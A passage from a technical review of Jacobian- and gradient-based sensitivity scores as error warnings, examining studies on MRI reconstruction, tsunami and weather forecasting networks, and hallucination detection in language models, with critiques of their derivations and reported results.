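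The Jacobian determines the error that noise adds, but not the error the model would make without noise. For example, if the error without noise has length 3 and noise typically adds an error of length 4, the total is about 5. If the error without noise is 12 instead, the total rises to about 12.6 with the same Jacobian. So a sensitivity score should work well where noise causes most of the error, and badly where the model is systematically wrong.

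### Reconstructing MRI scans

An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies that make up an image, and software converts these measurements into the image itself. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested a sensitivity score on AUTOMAP, a neural network that does this conversion. The network takes in 32,768 numbers and produces an image of 128 by 128 pixels. They trained it on 50,000 brain images, then tested it on 5,000 other brain images and 5,000 knee images.

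Their score takes two runs of the network:

1. Reconstruct the image from the scanner's data.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the data, with a standard deviation 5% as large as that of the data, and reconstruct the image again.
3. Divide the change in the image by the change in the data.

Bhutto and colleagues call this ratio the local Lipschitz value, although they compute it from one random step rather than the worst step in a neighbourhood. For small noise, the ratio is close to $\|J\|_F/\sqrt{32{,}768}$.

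On the brain images, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.8475 with the mean absolute error of the reconstruction. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by ratio and by error gives the same order. The correlation was 0.71 for a different network that removes noise from MRI images, and 0.77 for one that fills in missing views in CT scans. These strong correlations fit the formula above, since all three networks have to suppress noise.

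However, part of the correlation may result from how the error is measured. The paper doesn't specify whether the error is measured on the clean reconstruction or the noisy one. If it is the noisy one, the error already includes the change that the ratio measures. Brightness could also contribute to the correlation, because the same relative error produces a larger absolute error in a brighter image.

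### Where the 99.94% comes from

The paper's abstract credits a "local Lipschitz-based metric" with an AUROC of 99.94% for telling knee images from brain images. The ratio didn't achieve that. Bhutto and colleagues tested two scores, each on a single network, a network with dropout, and an ensemble of five networks:

| Measure | Single network | With dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, correlation with error on brains | 0.8475 | 0.8687 | 0.8578 |
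| Ratio, AUROC for knees against brains | 0.8777 | 0.8760 | 0.8792 |
| Output variance, AUROC for knees against brains | 0.9994 | 0.9743 | 0.9529 |

The 99.94% figure is for the variance of the single network's output across four noisy copies of the input. For dropout, the variance is across 50 runs with different units switched off, and for the ensemble it is across the five networks. The ratio scored roughly 88% in all three cases.

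The success of the output variance under noise may not be evidence for the Jacobian, even though both measure sensitivity. For small noise with standard deviation $s$, the total variance is about $s^2\|J\|_F^2$. If $s$ were the same for every scan, the variance and the ratio would rank the scans almost identically. The rankings clearly differed, probably because $s$ was a percentage of the spread of the input data. The variance would then partly measure the scale of the scanner's signal, which anyone can read from the data without running a network. Comparing the variance with that scale alone would show whether the scale explains its success.

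The test was also easy because the knee scans differed from the training data in body part, type of scan and sometimes magnet strength. A hospital already knows which body part it scanned, so testing on scans of unusual brains would be more useful.

All three figures in the first row of the table are correlations for the noise ratio, which the researchers computed from the average output of each method. They don't show whether the ratio ranks errors better than dropout variance or ensemble disagreement does. The only comparison of that kind is a set of maps for one scan, where the dropout and ensemble maps highlighted bright, textured areas that didn't match the areas with large errors. The ratio does take much less computation than dropout, since it needs two runs instead of 50.

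### A threshold and a fallback

Bhutto and colleagues propose that hospitals compare each scan's ratio with a threshold. If the ratio is below the threshold, the hospital keeps the network's image. Otherwise it reconstructs the scan with another method.

To choose the threshold, they sort the brain images by ratio and remove those with the highest ratios step by step, recording the average error of the remaining images each time. A radiologist decides how large this average may be, which determines the share of scans that must go to the other method.

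The last step is slightly wrong because the paper takes the threshold from a plot of the average ratio among the remaining images, when it should use the highest ratio. Suppose five scans have ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the radiologist wants to send only the worst one elsewhere. The remaining four have an average ratio of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 would also reject two of them. The threshold should lie between 0.8 and 1.0.

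A threshold chosen on brain scans may also fail on other scans. The correlation between the ratio and the error fell to 0.4362 on the knee images. Some knee images had a low ratio but a large error, so the checkpoint could accept them. These images were bright and filled the frame, unlike the training images. Bhutto and colleagues suggest using such cases to find gaps in the training data. This seems sensible, but identifying the cases requires knowing the correct image.

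### Forecasting a tsunami

The tsunami model that Rim and colleagues analysed has a similar noise problem. It was trained on 1,300 simulated earthquakes, and real data would contain noise that the simulations lack. The model's input is 92,160 numbers, which describe ground movement at 60 satellite positioning stations in three directions and at 512 points in time. Its output is the water level at three gauges over several hours.

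Rim and colleagues changed the input in several ways and measured how far the forecast moved. The percentages are relative to the length of the original input or forecast.

| Change to the input | Size of change | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change found by an attack algorithm | 0.5% | 36% |
| The part of that change in the unstable directions | 0.5% | 34% |
| A step along a single unstable direction | 0.5% | 29% |
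| Brownian noise | 5% | 24% |
| The same noise without its part in the unstable directions | under 5% | 3% |

In the second row, they scaled the remaining part back up to 0.5%. They also removed the unstable directions from the attack, which reduced its effect to 3% according to the text and 8% according to a figure caption.

Under the attack, the relative change in the forecast was 72 times the relative change in the input, compared with about 5 times under Brownian noise. In 1,000 samples of each kind of noise, the factor never went much above 5 or 6, and Rim and colleagues define instability as a factor of 20. If the response is proportional, Brownian noise of 0.5% would move the forecast by only about 2.4%, compared with 36% for the attack. Ordinary noise is therefore still a problem, but a much smaller one.

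The type of noise matters a great deal. White noise, whose values at different moments are independent, had little effect on the forecast. Brownian noise accumulates random steps, so it drifts slowly, as the ground may do in an earthquake. A monitor that tested this model with white noise, as the usual estimate of the Frobenius norm does, would miss the problem. The monitor should use noise that resembles the actual instruments' errors, or put the covariance of those errors into the formula $J\,\Sigma_x J^\top$.

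### Finding the unstable directions

Rim and colleagues found these directions by writing the network's output as a matrix times its input:

$$f(x) = F(x)\,x, \qquad F(x) = F_0 + F_\sigma(x)$$

$F_0$ is the product of the layers' weight matrices and is the same for every input. $F_\sigma(x)$ contains the effect of the ReLU units and changes with the input.

The derivation starts from the fact that ReLU turns a vector $z$ into $(z + |z|)/2$, where $|z|$ has the same entries without their minus signs. Since $z$ and $|z|$ have the same length, a reflection can turn one into the other. Let $v$ be the vector $|z| - z$ rescaled to length 1. Then

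$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)\,z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z$$

So at a given input, each ReLU layer acts like the identity matrix minus a matrix of rank 1, which responds to only one direction. Multiplying the layers together produces very many terms, but Rim and colleagues prove that all of them except $F_0$ add up to a matrix of rank at most $L-1$ for a network with $L$ weight layers. The tsunami network has 17 convolutional layers, so $F_\sigma(x)$ responds to at most 16 of the 92,160 input directions. This helps explain why white noise had so little effect, because only about 1.3% of its length typically falls within any 16 directions.

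$F(x)$ reproduces the output at $x$, but it is not in general the Jacobian. Take a single ReLU layer at $z = (1, -1, -2)$. Here $|z| - z = (0, 2, 4)$, so $v = (0, 1, 2)/\sqrt5$, and the two matrices are

$$I - vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & -0.4 \\ 0 & -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both turn $z$ into $(1, 0, 0)$, the correct output. If the second entry rises from −1 to −0.9, it is still negative, so the output doesn't change, as the Jacobian predicts. The frozen matrix predicts a change of $(0, 0.08, -0.04)$. The paper's statement that the frozen matrix matches the network to first order is therefore wrong in general. The tsunami network uses leaky ReLU units, which halve negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so the mismatch is half as large.

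The results in the table still hold, because Rim and colleagues ran the actual network on every changed input. But someone building a monitor would do better to find the most sensitive directions from the Jacobian itself, by power iteration.

The filtering result is also hard to apply to real earthquakes. The researchers had added the noise themselves, so they could remove the unstable directions from the noise alone. In a real earthquake, the noise and the signal arrive together. Filtering the whole input would also remove part of the real ground movement, including the part that $F_\sigma(x)$ needs to produce the forecast.

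Rim and colleagues suggest that their analysis could detect unstable inputs, but they didn't test it as an alarm, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate. They also analysed only one of the 25 networks in the original forecasting ensemble.

### Singular vectors in weather forecasting

Real tsunamis respond smoothly to changes in the earthquake, as Rim and colleagues point out, so the large swings in their forecasts are a fault of the model. The atmosphere, however, amplifies small errors itself. Forecasters have used singular vectors to deal with this since the 1990s, according to *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025).

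The relevant Jacobian describes how the state of the atmosphere at the end of a forecast responds to its state at the start. The leading singular vectors are its most sensitive directions, the patterns of starting error that grow fastest. Forecasters use them as follows:

1. Choose a time window. An abstract from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems describes one of 48 hours, short enough for linearization to be useful and long enough for errors to grow.
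2. Compute the leading singular vectors. Forecasters usually measure the size of a change by its energy, so that they can combine changes in wind and temperature.
3. Scale these patterns to the size of plausible errors in the starting state, and add them to it.
4. Run a forecast from each altered state. If the forecasts spread widely, the weather is hard to predict.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF)'s *IFS Documentation Cycle CY25r1* (2003) describes an ensemble of 50 such forecasts. The *IFS Documentation* for ECMWF's current system still covers singular vectors, but the centre now also uses differences between parallel estimates of the current weather. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*, those differences cover the globe more evenly but don't grow enough during the forecast.

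Random noise would be a poor substitute for singular vectors. Suppose a day of weather triples errors in one direction and halves them in 1,000 others. An error of length 1 in the growing direction reaches 3 after one day. An error of the same length in a random direction shrinks to about 0.51 after one day and 0.38 after two, then rises to 0.86 on day three and 2.6 on day four as its growing part dominates. The members of an ensemble started from random noise would therefore agree closely for the first few days, whether or not the forecast was reliable.

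Winkler and Denhard saw this pattern in Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model. Random noise shrank sharply in the first forecast step and took about four days to return to its original size, while singular vectors grew from the start. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* found a similar dip and rise over ten days, though the six models it compared responded very differently to the same noise.

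*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that the error caused by noise grew exponentially early on in Google DeepMind's GraphCast but levelled off in Pangu-Weather and two other models. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on the model as well as the weather.

A traditional weather model needs two extra programs to compute singular vectors, one for $Jv$ and one for $J^\top u$, and both are laborious to maintain. Neural networks provide these products automatically. Winkler and Denhard instead ran the ordinary forecast from slightly altered states and used the differences to build a small matrix. Using 96 directions in a state of about 13 million variables, they found patterns that grew immediately. They didn't check whether forecasts were worse on days with larger singular values.

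### When a large Jacobian is correct

A model of a sensitive system ought to be sensitive, so there are four possible cases:

| | Real system is stable | Real system is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is sensitive** | A fault in the model, as with the tsunami network | Correct, but the forecast is uncertain if the input is noisy |
| **Model is stable** | Correct | False reassurance |

A Jacobian norm can't separate the two cases in the top row, a faulty model and a sensitive system, because it is computed from the model alone. An alarm may be justified in both, since noise in the input makes the forecast unreliable either way. But a faulty model needs replacing or retraining, while a sensitive system calls for better measurements or a range of forecasts instead of one. If the input is exact, the model's sensitivity does no harm when it matches the system's.

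To tell true sensitivity from spurious sensitivity, we need to compare the model's sensitivities with correct ones. Chen, Zhan and colleagues did this for a simulated fluid heated from below and cooled from above (*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, 2026). They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, then computed how sensitive each network's prediction of the temperature in a small region was to the state of the fluid 20 steps earlier. They computed the correct sensitivities from the simulation's own equations.

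| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine with the correct gradient | Relative error of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

These are approximate averages over 20 test simulations. All four networks forecast the fluid well, but three had gradients with a relative error above 1, which is worse than a gradient of zero everywhere. The second-best forecaster had one of the two worst gradients. Chen and colleagues also made larger changes to the starting state, and each network responded much as its gradient predicted. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly, but the networks were sensitive to the wrong changes in the starting state.

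This is a problem for anyone who uses a Jacobian to put error bars on a forecast, because an accurate network can still give wrong error bars. The result is weaker evidence about whether a Jacobian can warn of bad forecasts, because Chen and colleagues compared networks with each other and didn't test whether a network's worst gradients coincided with its worst forecasts.

The exact gradients of real weather are unknown, but those of a physics-based model can serve as an approximate reference. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) studied Xynthia, a 2010 storm in Europe. It used an AI model called SFNO to compute how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the weather 36 hours earlier. The gradients closely resembled those from an earlier physics-based study, and both showed high sensitivity to a narrow band of moist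 air near the Azores. SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, which no known physical mechanism explains. The comparison was by eye and covered one storm, which was in SFNO's training data.

Other results are less favourable. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites earlier work that found unphysical sensitivities in GraphCast and in NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations.

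Where no reference exists, Chen and colleagues suggest three checks, which they applied to a network that predicts El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The network's gradients were consistent across 11 past events, matched its response to larger input changes, and agreed with the known precursors of El Niño. Only the last check provides evidence about the real ocean. A network with spurious sensitivities could pass the other two, as the fluid networks' faithful but wrong gradients show.

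### Models that are too stable

AI weather models can also give false reassurance. In a physics-based model, very small starting errors grow fastest, because small-scale motions amplify them and pass them on to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, no matter how good the measurements are.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI models lack the butterfly effect. Small errors grow in these models, but at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four AI models designed to produce ensembles also don't reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences well.

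Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. But errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those in a physics-based model, so the version with the less realistic sensitivity made the better forecasts. Some of the 1-hour version's lost accuracy may instead come from having to run 24 times as often, since its own errors can build up.

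A simpler system supports their explanation. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, with long time steps, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on all the variables, but errors in its forecasts grew at about an eighth of the true rate. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without learning how they amplify errors.

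A low Jacobian norm in such a model partly reflects what the training data left out, so we can't conclude from it that the atmosphere is predictable that day. But the problem may be modest for starting errors of realistic size, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger errors grew at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) ran GraphCast for a month with real observations, and its ensemble had about the same spread and error patterns as a physics-based model's.

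### A second model as a referee

Testing whether two models respond to the same change can also reveal spurious sensitivity. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting weather so that its forecast would match what later happened. Across 732 starting times, this cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. But when Pangu-Weather started from the same adjusted weather, its error fell by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the starting weather.

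They then let the procedure also adjust a small correction to GraphCast's weights, and they checked each change to the starting weather on Pangu-Weather. They kept the change only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, the procedure could change only the weights at that step. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as they had without the check.

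The procedure requires data on the weather that actually occurred, so it can't give advance warning. The same is true of the gradient of the forecast error, which *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) uses to trace errors back to the starting state. A live monitor could still adapt the procedure by checking whether a second model responds as strongly to the same small change. If only one model does, the sensitivity is more likely to be spurious. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the sensitivity is real, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on the same historical weather dataset and may have learned the same false patterns.

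## Can it flag wrong answers from language models?

A scan or a weather map is a list of numbers, so it is easy to define a small change to it. A language model instead reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token such as "Paris" can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Derivatives therefore exist only inside the model, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Each layer then produces new lists, called hidden states, and the last hidden state determines the logits for the next token. Any of these numbers can change by a small amount, so researchers can compute a Jacobian with respect to any of them.

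The full Jacobian is impractical to compute, though. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so a 26-token question has about 106,000 input values. The model chooses each token of its answer from about 128,000 candidates, so the Jacobian for each answer token has nearly 14 billion entries.

A small step in embedding space also needn't match any real change of wording, because most points near an embedding don't belong to any token. A rewording is a large jump. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the two by linearization. If $e$ and $e'$ represent two prompts with the same meaning, then approximately

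$$|\log p(e') - \log p(e)| \;\leq\; \|\nabla \log p(e)\|\;\|e' - e\|$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next token. This bound correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But they also found that language models spread prompts with the same meaning apart instead of clustering them. The distance $\|e' - e\|$ can then be large, and the gradient alone doesn't show how much a rewording will matter.

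Finally, an answer is a sequence of words, and often only some of them are wrong. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the only wrong word is the last one, so averaging a score over the sentence weakens the warning. Different sentences can also mean the same thing. A model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" looks uncertain about the answer when only the wording is in doubt.

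### Checks that need no gradients

The simplest warning scores use the model's token probabilities. Token entropy, for example, measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens at each step.

Semantic entropy deals with the rewording problem:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. The software library *probly* (2026) does this with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies another.
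3. Let $q_c$ be the share of answers in group $c$, and compute $-\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$.

If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times, seven answers of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne give a score of 0.80. Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are all Canberra or all Sydney, so the score can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Its performance also depends heavily on the questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), its AUROC for a 1B model was 0.769 on one benchmark and 0.540 on another.

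A paraphrase test also changes the wording of the question, which makes it the closest text equivalent to a finite difference with a realistic step. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases made a model's confidence match its accuracy better, without lowering the accuracy. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison in training, penalizing a model on inputs where harmless rewording changes its output by more than a multiple of its entropy. If this works, the model's own uncertainty becomes a better warning, and a separate sensitivity score adds less.

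All of these checks tend to miss errors that the model makes confidently and repeatedly. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list this as a common failure of uncertainty-based detectors. Such errors can come from the prompt as well as from training. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text in the prompt often made models consistently wrong.

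### Four methods that use derivatives

Four methods published in 2026 differentiate something inside the model.

| Method | What it differentiates | With respect to | Extra computation | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPGS | Loss on the main name in the answer | Weights of the last layer | Two forward and two backward passes | Mostly 7B and 8B, up to 14B |
| Token Constraint Bound | Next-token probabilities | Last hidden state | A formula, no backward pass | Mainly one 8B model |
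| HeadEntropy | Attention weights | Attention scores | Under 1% | Five, from 1.7B to 32B |
| Grad Detect | Loss on a fixed one-word reply | Weights in every layer | One forward and one backward pass | Eleven, from 1B to 12B |

None of them computes the Jacobian of the answer with respect to the question. The second and third use Jacobians of single steps inside the network, and the other two use weight gradients.

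### Noise in the question, gradients in the weights

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, target the repeated, confident errors directly. Their idea is that a well-supported fact survives small changes to the weights, while a memorized error depends on a precise setting of them. Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), works as follows:

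1. Let the model answer, and use a second model to pick out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the loss on that name, with the model's own answer as the label, and its gradient $g$ with respect to the last layer's weights.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the question's embeddings, and compute the gradient again. Call it $g'$.
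4. Report $\|g\|\,(1 - \cos(g, g'))$, which is high when the gradient is long and the noise changes its direction.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B on three sets of factual questions. "Repeated answers" means questions where five randomly sampled answers largely agreed. Length-normalized entropy averages the negative log-probability per token, and EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers.

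| Questions | Length-normalized entropy | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 0.598 | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.813 |
| SQuAD, all | 0.623 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.774 |
| Natural Questions, all | 0.637 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.771 |
| TriviaQA, repeated answers | 0.582 | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| SQuAD, repeated answers | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.586 | 0.782 |
| Natural Questions, repeated answers | 0.536 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
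| TriviaQA, all, word-overlap labels | 0.646 | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.776 |
| SQuAD, all, word-overlap labels | 0.680 | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.717 |
| Natural Questions, all, word-overlap labels | 0.696 | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.739 |

The middle rows are the most interesting because a score that can find errors among repeated answers would catch mistakes that sampling misses. In those rows, the lead is large on SQuAD and small on the other two datasets.

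The last three rows show how much the result depends on grading. In the first six rows, answers were graded against the reference using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. In the last three, they were graded by the number of shared words. Over three models and four datasets, EPGS came first in all 12 comparisons with BERTScore labels but in only 6 of 12 with word-overlap labels. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to word overlap marking correct paraphrases as wrong. That is a fair complaint, but the BERTScore labels have problems too. One of the paper's examples of a confident error is the answer "GED" to a question about a certificate often earned after high school, but the reference answer, "elementary school education certificate", can't be right.

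Some of the baselines also look weak. On SQuAD with Llama-2-7B, semantic entropy scored 0.484, worse than guessing, while a simpler version that only counts the answers in each group scored 0.665.

Results on other models are mostly favourable. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model tested, EPGS scored between 0.763 and 0.817 and led on all three datasets. Liew and colleagues expect false alarms on rare facts, because a model may also have memorized these from very few examples.

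*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for a related score, the squared length of the prediction's weight gradient, which had an AUROC near chance on TriviaQA. A classifier trained on the uncertainty scores of three models did no better than chance on a fourth, where long gradients sometimes accompanied correct answers rather than wrong ones. The paper suggests that factual errors can occur without any disagreement among plausible weights, which directly challenges the reasoning behind EPGS.

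### Is noise in the embeddings equivalent to a change in the weights?

EPGS adds noise to the question but is supposed to reveal sensitivity to the weights. Liew and colleagues connect the two with a lemma. It says that for a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings, some change $\nu$ to the last layer's weights has the same effect on the loss, to first order:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,E+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta+\nu,\,E)$$

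The proof is short. Let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the last layer. By linearization, the noise changes it by $\Delta h \approx J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of all the earlier layers. If the last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, the noise changes the result by $W\Delta h$. The weight change

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\Delta h\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

produces the same result without any noise, since $\Delta W\,h = W\Delta h$.

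This algebra is correct for one matrix acting on one hidden state. According to a theorem that follows, the gradient after the noise is at most about $\lambda_{\max}\|\nu\|$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and measures how sharply the loss curves.

The theorem doesn't justify the score, for several reasons. It assumes that the gradient is zero before the noise is added, but the score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so under this assumption it would be zero for every answer, right or wrong. The assumption is also doubtful, because training minimizes the average loss over a huge collection of text, not the loss on one answer. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120B open-weight model on a sample of text, which couldn't occur at a minimum. The model and text differ from those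 in the EPGS tests, so this is only a hint. Finally, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the gradient can be small even where the loss is sharply curved.

The size of the noise is a bigger problem. The lemma only covers small changes, but at the default setting the noise is 8 times as long as the original embeddings for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B, so little of the question can remain. Liew and colleagues report that the AUROC varies by under 2% across noise levels, and conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss. But their figures for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD range from 0.692 to 0.798. Where the AUROC is stable, a simpler explanation is that the score depends mainly on $\|g\|$, which has no noise in it.

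The paper also compares EPGS with dropout, which disturbs the network rather than the question. The two methods' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all six tests, and the paper calls this "proof" of the lemma.

Similar AUROCs don't show that adding noise to the embeddings is equivalent to changing the weights, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still flag different answers. The lemma also concerns small disturbances, and neither the default noise nor dropout of 30% of the units is small. The clearest counterexample comes from the same comparison, which includes irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "I just drank a coffee." On Llama-2-7B, that remark gave AUROCs of 0.760, 0.709 and 0.748, compared with 0.763, 0.692 and 0.695 for the embedding noise, but this doesn't show that mentioning coffee is equivalent to changing the weights. A better test would use tiny noise, calculate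 the matching weight change for each question, and check whether the two gradients agree.

The link with curvature has more direct evidence. On 50 facts and 50 confident errors from TriviaQA, the score correlated with $\lambda_{\max}$ at 0.855, and $\lambda_{\max}$ was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors. But both quantities tend to shrink as the model becomes more confident, and the sample included any answer with a probability above 80%, so confidence could still vary considerably. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole result, since gradients from the output layer did much worse than those from the last transformer layer. Still, two obvious baselines are missing: the probability of the name itself and $\|g\|$ alone.

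### How far can the last hidden state move?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a real Jacobian, though only of the model's final step. The last hidden state $h$ gives logits $Wh$, where row $w_i$ of $W$ belongs to token $i$. The Jacobian of the next-token probabilities $p$ is therefore

$$J = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W$$

Row $i$ of this matrix is $p_i(w_i - \mu)$, where $\mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$ is the average of the token vectors weighted by probability. That gives an exact formula for the norm:

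$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|_2^2$$

Their score, the Token Constraint Bound, is $\varepsilon / \|J\|_F$. To first order, it is a distance that $h$ can move before the probabilities change by more than $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon = 1$, which is very large, since two sets of probabilities can never be more than 1.41 apart and a change of 0.14 is enough to turn a 60–40 lead into a tie. So the bound is useful only for comparing predictions, not for predicting when the chosen token will flip.

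Suppose that all the token vectors are the same distance $D$ apart. The formula then gives:

| Next-token probabilities | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | $0.014D$ |
| 90% and 10% | $0.13D$ |
| 50% and 50% | $0.35D$ |
| 1% on each of 100 tokens | $0.07D$ |

The first three rows show the same saturation as in classifiers. The last row shows the same weakness with many-way ties, which matters more here because language models choose among so many tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens looks more stable than one that gives a single token 90%.

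On 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, so predictions looked more stable when the model was less certain. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, that correlation disappeared, and the bound rose with the logit margin, with a correlation of 0.62.

In one of the paper's case studies, Llama-3.1-8B solved a school maths problem correctly but got it wrong after each of seven changes to the prompt, such as adding "7 days" as a clarification. The original prompt had a bound of 8.2, and the changed prompts had higher bounds, from 10.4 to 49,450. An alarm for unstable predictions would therefore have flagged the correct answer first. This is only one problem, and the main text gives no AUROC to show how typical it is.

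The bound may be more useful for choosing prompts. When Liu and colleagues selected prompts for both accuracy and a high bound, worst-case accuracy under small changes was 65%, compared with 40% when they selected only for the probability of the right answer and 25% for the original prompts. This suggests that the bound tracks stability rather than correctness.

### Attention that could still change

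An attention head combines information from different tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens so far and turns the scores into weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ with a softmax. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the trace of that softmax's Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i a_i(1 - a_i) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2$$

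The trace is 0 if a head attends to only one token and close to 1 if it spreads its attention widely. The HeadEntropy score averages the trace over tokens and heads, and a higher score should mean a greater risk of error. The reasoning is that the attention patterns behind well-learned facts have stabilized during training, while diffuse patterns would still change with more training.

In a test on five training checkpoints of a 1B model, the trace fell slightly more between checkpoints on the questions the model had learned best than on others. The difference was statistically clear but only 0.0035, on a scale from 0 to 1.

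The table gives AUROCs for scores that need no labelled examples, averaged over five datasets (four for Qwen3-32B). The datasets cover trivia, questions that require combining several passages, medical exams, fact checking and mathematics. Attention score is an earlier statistic of the attention weights, and stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes next to its answer.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
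|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 |
| Stated confidence | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| Attention score | 0.501 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| HeadEntropy | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 |

HeadEntropy has the best average, but three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family. On Llama-3.1-8B it is barely better than chance, and token entropy is far better. Ostmeier and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but they point out that Llama was the only model that didn't write out its reasoning before answering. Response length may be involved, because a head can spread its attention over more tokens in a longer text, and models may reason for longer on questions they find hard. None of the nine baselines is response length, so we can't tell whether it matters.

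The trace is also an odd measure of sensitivity. A head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens has a trace of 0.5, and one that spreads it evenly over 100 tokens has a trace of 0.99. The spectral norm, which measures worst-case sensitivity, reverses the order, at 0.5 and 0.01, and so does the Frobenius norm. (Nair proved that 0.5 is the limit for softmax's spectral norm, and attention scores in GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B came within 0.001 of it in his tests.) HeadEntropy is better described as a measure of how diffuse attention is, so its success on Qwen3 is weak evidence that a large Jacobian signals an error.

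Labelled examples help when they come from the same dataset as the questions being tested. A classifier trained on the separate values for each head reached an average AUROC of 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset, matching a classifier trained on hidden states. On a different dataset, it did no better than the plain average.

### Gradients of "Sure" and "Unfortunately"

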